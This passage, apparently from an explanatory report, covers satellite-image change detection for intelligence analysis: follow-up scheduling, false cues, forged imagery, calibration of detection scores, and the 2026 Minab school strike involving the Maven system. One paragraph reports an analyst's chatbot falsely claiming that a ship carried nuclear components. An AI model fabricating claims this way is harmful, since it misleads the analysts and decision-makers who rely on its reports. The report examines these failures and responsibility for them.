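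Waiting for a later pass also has a cost. For ships, the framework calculates an image's value as:

u = s × e^(−0.2t)

Here s is the priority score and t is the number of hours since the cue. After three hours, the image has 55 percent of its initial value, because the ship could have moved a long way by then.

Weissman and colleagues tested the scheduler on ship data from 30 March 2024, off the US East Coast. Four ships had strayed more than three kilometres from their predicted positions, and each produced a cue. The researchers added 100 invented targets at random places and simulated three commercial satellites, each of which passed once for about 80 to 90 seconds. At least one satellite could usefully photograph 85 of the 104 targets, and the scheduler found slots for 81 to 83 of them. It made little difference whether the scheduler favoured the most valuable orders or those with the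 fewest alternative slots.

The test was not demanding, since the scheduler could fill nearly every feasible order. The orders also allowed total cloud cover and any viewing angle, so a real operator would get fewer usable pictures. Each order covered a square only 200 metres wide around a ship's predicted position, although the forecasting model's reported error was about 1.5 kilometres after one hour and 4.8 kilometres after three. Real images usually cover a wider area, but an order could still count as filled without the ship being in the picture.

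The test also did not measure how much satellite time false cues waste. Suppose the agency that compares 20,000 image pairs a day can buy 50 follow-up images a day, and its software orders them as cues arrive. At the lower alert threshold, where 8 percent of cues are real, about four of the 50 images will show a real change. At the higher threshold, where 41 percent are real, about 20 will. The remaining images use satellite time that another analyst wanted, and she may never learn why her request went unfilled.

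A false cue can also lead to more false cues. If the follow-up image is taken from a different angle, leaning buildings and new shadows may make it differ from the site's history, which would trigger another order at the sixth step. The agency could limit the number of automatic orders each day and have an analyst briefly check any order that would displace someone else's before it is placed. At two minutes a cue, reviewing the higher threshold's 170 cues takes under six hours, and the agency could then use nearly all its 50 images for changes that an analyst had judged worth another look.

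### Altered and AI-made images

Confirmation fails if the confirming image is a forgery. Someone with ordinary editing software can copy forest over a launcher, and image generators can produce a convincing overhead view of a base that doesn't exist. A forgery is harder to suspect in the older baseline image than in the new one. If the forger adds a building to the baseline, the genuine new image will make it look as if the building was demolished.

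An agency's own satellites are the hardest source to tamper with, because the agency controls the data from the camera to the screen. Tampering is a greater risk with pictures from resellers, news sites and social media, which are becoming more important sources. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the US military added more open-source material to its checks on targets this year. Such material can include invented pictures even when nobody intends to deceive. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) illustrates a real missile strike with an AI-generated picture of the damaged school. The caption discloses this, but a program that collects pictures without their captions would lose the warning.

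The analyst can check a picture's stated time against the shadows in it. If the sun was 40 degrees above the horizon at that time, a hangar 10 metres high should cast a shadow of about 12 metres on level ground. A 20-metre shadow would mean the sun was at 27 degrees, so either the time or the picture is wrong. She can also check whether the named satellite passed over the place at that time.

A careful forger will get the shadows right, so it is safer to obtain the original file from the satellite's operator, or an image of the same place taken that day by a different company. Ten websites that show the same picture count as one source. Analysts can also wrongly reject a genuine image because a government that dislikes it calls it a fake, and the operator's original is the best answer to that claim too.

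### What Directive 203 asks for

US analysts must write up their findings according to Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive sets out nine tradecraft standards, four of which matter most for a change cue.

The analyst must describe her sources and what affects their quality, including possible deception and the "age and continued currency of information". For the hilltop, that means giving the date of each image and saying that a program found the change. She must also explain how uncertain her judgements are and why, and keep those judgements separate from what the images show. She must assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have serious consequences.

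For probability, the directive prescribes seven terms, each with a range:

| Term | Probability (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 |
| Unlikely | 20–45 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 |
| Likely | 55–80 |
| Very likely | 80–95 |
| Almost certain | 95–99 |

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. For example, an analyst could have high confidence that a coin toss has a roughly even chance of landing heads. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence. It does not define high, moderate or low confidence, so two agencies may use the words differently.

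A report on the hilltop might read:

> Satellite images from 3 and 9 June show six cleared pads in a ring, with long metal objects on four of them. Change detection software first flagged the site. It is likely a surface-to-air missile site. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because no image is sharp enough to identify the objects. The main alternative is a fuel depot, which would be more likely if we saw tanks or pipework. We have no evidence of the owner's intentions.

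### Why a score is not the probability of the judgement

Suppose the software gave the hilltop a score of 0.96. An analyst who copied that number into her report would have to call the missile site almost certain. She can find out what such scores are worth with a calibration check, which sorts past cues by score and counts how many were real. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 percent of cues that score 0.8 are real. Here are invented results for 800 cues:

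| Average score | Cues checked | Real changes | Share real (%) | Term for the score | Term for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 200 | 18 | 9 | Likely | Very unlikely |
| 0.75 | 200 | 32 | 16 | Likely | Very unlikely |
| 0.85 | 200 | 58 | 29 | Very likely | Unlikely |
| 0.96 | 200 | 96 | 48 | Almost certain | Roughly even chance |

The scores are too high by 55 percentage points on average. They still rank the cues well, because real changes are more common among cues with higher scores, so the agency can keep using them to sort the queue. On screen, it can replace each score with the measured share of real changes among cues with that score. The 48 percent figure, based on 200 cues, has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

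The agency should test the conversion on cues that were not used to create it. If 90 of the next 200 cues in the top group (45 percent) are real, the conversion is still accurate. If only 40 are real after the first snow, the agency needs a separate table for winter.

The calibrated score of 48 percent is the chance of a relevant change of any kind, while the analyst wants to know whether the hilltop is a missile site. If one in ten such changes in this region is a missile site, the chance that the hilltop is one starts at about 5 percent. The ring of pads raised that chance to 20 percent, and the radar image raised it to 67 percent. The software didn't use the radar image. It based its score on the same optical pictures that the analyst examined, so she can't treat the score as a second source.

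### The machine-generated label

Some NGA products now reach readers without an analyst in between. In June 2025, Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that the agency had begun putting them in a standard template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth, then the director, suggested that NGA was the first US intelligence agency to do this routinely.

The template includes a matrix that shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. Software fills it in automatically for each product. If a machine only distributes an analyst's finding, the remaining risks are mostly delay and delivery to the wrong address. If it interprets the image, no person has checked whether an apparent change is only a shadow, and the reader may be the first to consider whether the finding is true. NGA would not release an image of the template or its full text,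 so outsiders can't judge how clearly it makes this distinction.

Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at, so that they could weigh the risk and ask more questions. He also said that in targeting, warning and safety of navigation, a person may need to double-check the model.

No published evidence shows how readers treat the label. They might ask more questions, as he hoped, or stop noticing it once it appears on everything they read. They might also trust a labelled product more because it seems objective. Users in one of Dorton's interviews passed quick AI estimates to their superiors as facts, which is a reason for caution. NGA could test the label by planting errors in some products, giving the same products to two groups of readers, one with the label and one without, and counting how many each group questions.

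### When a cue feeds a target list

Unlike a mistaken report, a mistaken strike can't be corrected the following week. The attacker also has a legal duty to verify that a target is military. The people who check a target need to know whether a site has stopped being military, but a detector trained to find new barracks could classify a playground as clutter.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. By 2017 it apparently had its own entrances and walls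 separating it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. US databases still listed the site as military.

An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN source's account that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes. This may be the same episode. The failure came at the last step after a cue, recording the result where others will find it. A better change detector could have saved the school only if its finding had reached the people who chose the targets.

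Software for comparing images was available. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, described the usual practice, in which reviewers check each target a day or two before a strike and request an automated comparison if they notice an anomaly. Nobody has established whether anyone requested one for Minab. The practice is weak because a reviewer who sees only a recent image and a record listing the site as military has little reason to request a comparison. If the software ran on every target, a comparison would not depend on a reviewer first suspecting a problem.

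Albergotti blamed people for the error, while the officials in Bloomberg's later account also blamed overreliance on the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The two accounts are partly compatible, since people had left the record out of date, and others may then have expected the software to catch the mistake.

| Claim about Minab | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The target record was out of date | Strong: several news organisations' sources agree, and satellite images show the changes |
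| Maven recommended the site for the first day | Officials told Bloomberg, according to Torpey; the Pentagon has not confirmed it |
| Some users expected Maven to flag stale records | The same officials; they could not explain why users expected this |
| Change detection software examined the site before the strike and missed the school | No evidence that anyone ran it |
| A machine made the final decision | No evidence; Pentagon officials say that human commanders decide on strikes |

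The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is also unclear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says such models summarise documents for the system and are far from able to make targeting decisions. Neither account establishes that Claude selected the school.

The pace of the strikes made checking harder. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Torpey reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

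Since then, the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Torpey cites a person familiar with the work who said the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many they miss or how many warnings are false. The Yeshiva World adds that Maven cannot correct the official databases itself. A person still has to correct them, or the same stale record will reappear in the next target list.

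Two other cases are less directly about imagery. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot falsely stated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Checking any independent source might have exposed the error. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early use of Maven in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced and found no evidence that the software reduced it. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change over the same period. But the finding is a reason not to assume that faster detection makes strikes more precise.

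These questions matter more as use grows. Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*) reports a Pentagon official's September figure for Maven users that is five times the one Whitworth gave in May 2025, although the two figures may have been counted differently.

### Who answers for an image nobody opened

An analyst who wrongly rejects a cue is identifiable as the person who made that decision, but when the software sends no cue and nobody opens the image, no analyst has decided anything. Directive 203 makes the head of each agency responsible for ensuring that its analytic products meet the standards, but an unopened image leads to no product that could be reviewed.

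The companies are unlikely to accept the blame. After Minab, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government remains primarily responsible for data quality. Some users had apparently assumed that the software would check the data, so in practice nobody took responsibility for checking it.

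Under the law of war, responsibility stays with the state and its commanders. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission said the country "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The United States has not accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that whether a targeting error is a war crime depends heavily on the circumstances. A commander who relied on the absence of a cue would therefore have to show that this was a reasonable way to check the target, which is difficult if nobody had measured how often the system misses changes at such sites.

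Inside an agency, responsibility falls most fairly on whoever decided that analysts could skip uncued images. In the airfield example, that decision meant accepting about four missed changes a month to save some 78 hours of analysts' time. For each use, a named official should sign off on the alert threshold, the expected number of misses and the random checks. Four misses a month may be acceptable for routine monitoring of airfields. For a target list, the official should require a person to look at a current image of every site, whether or not the software has flagged a change.
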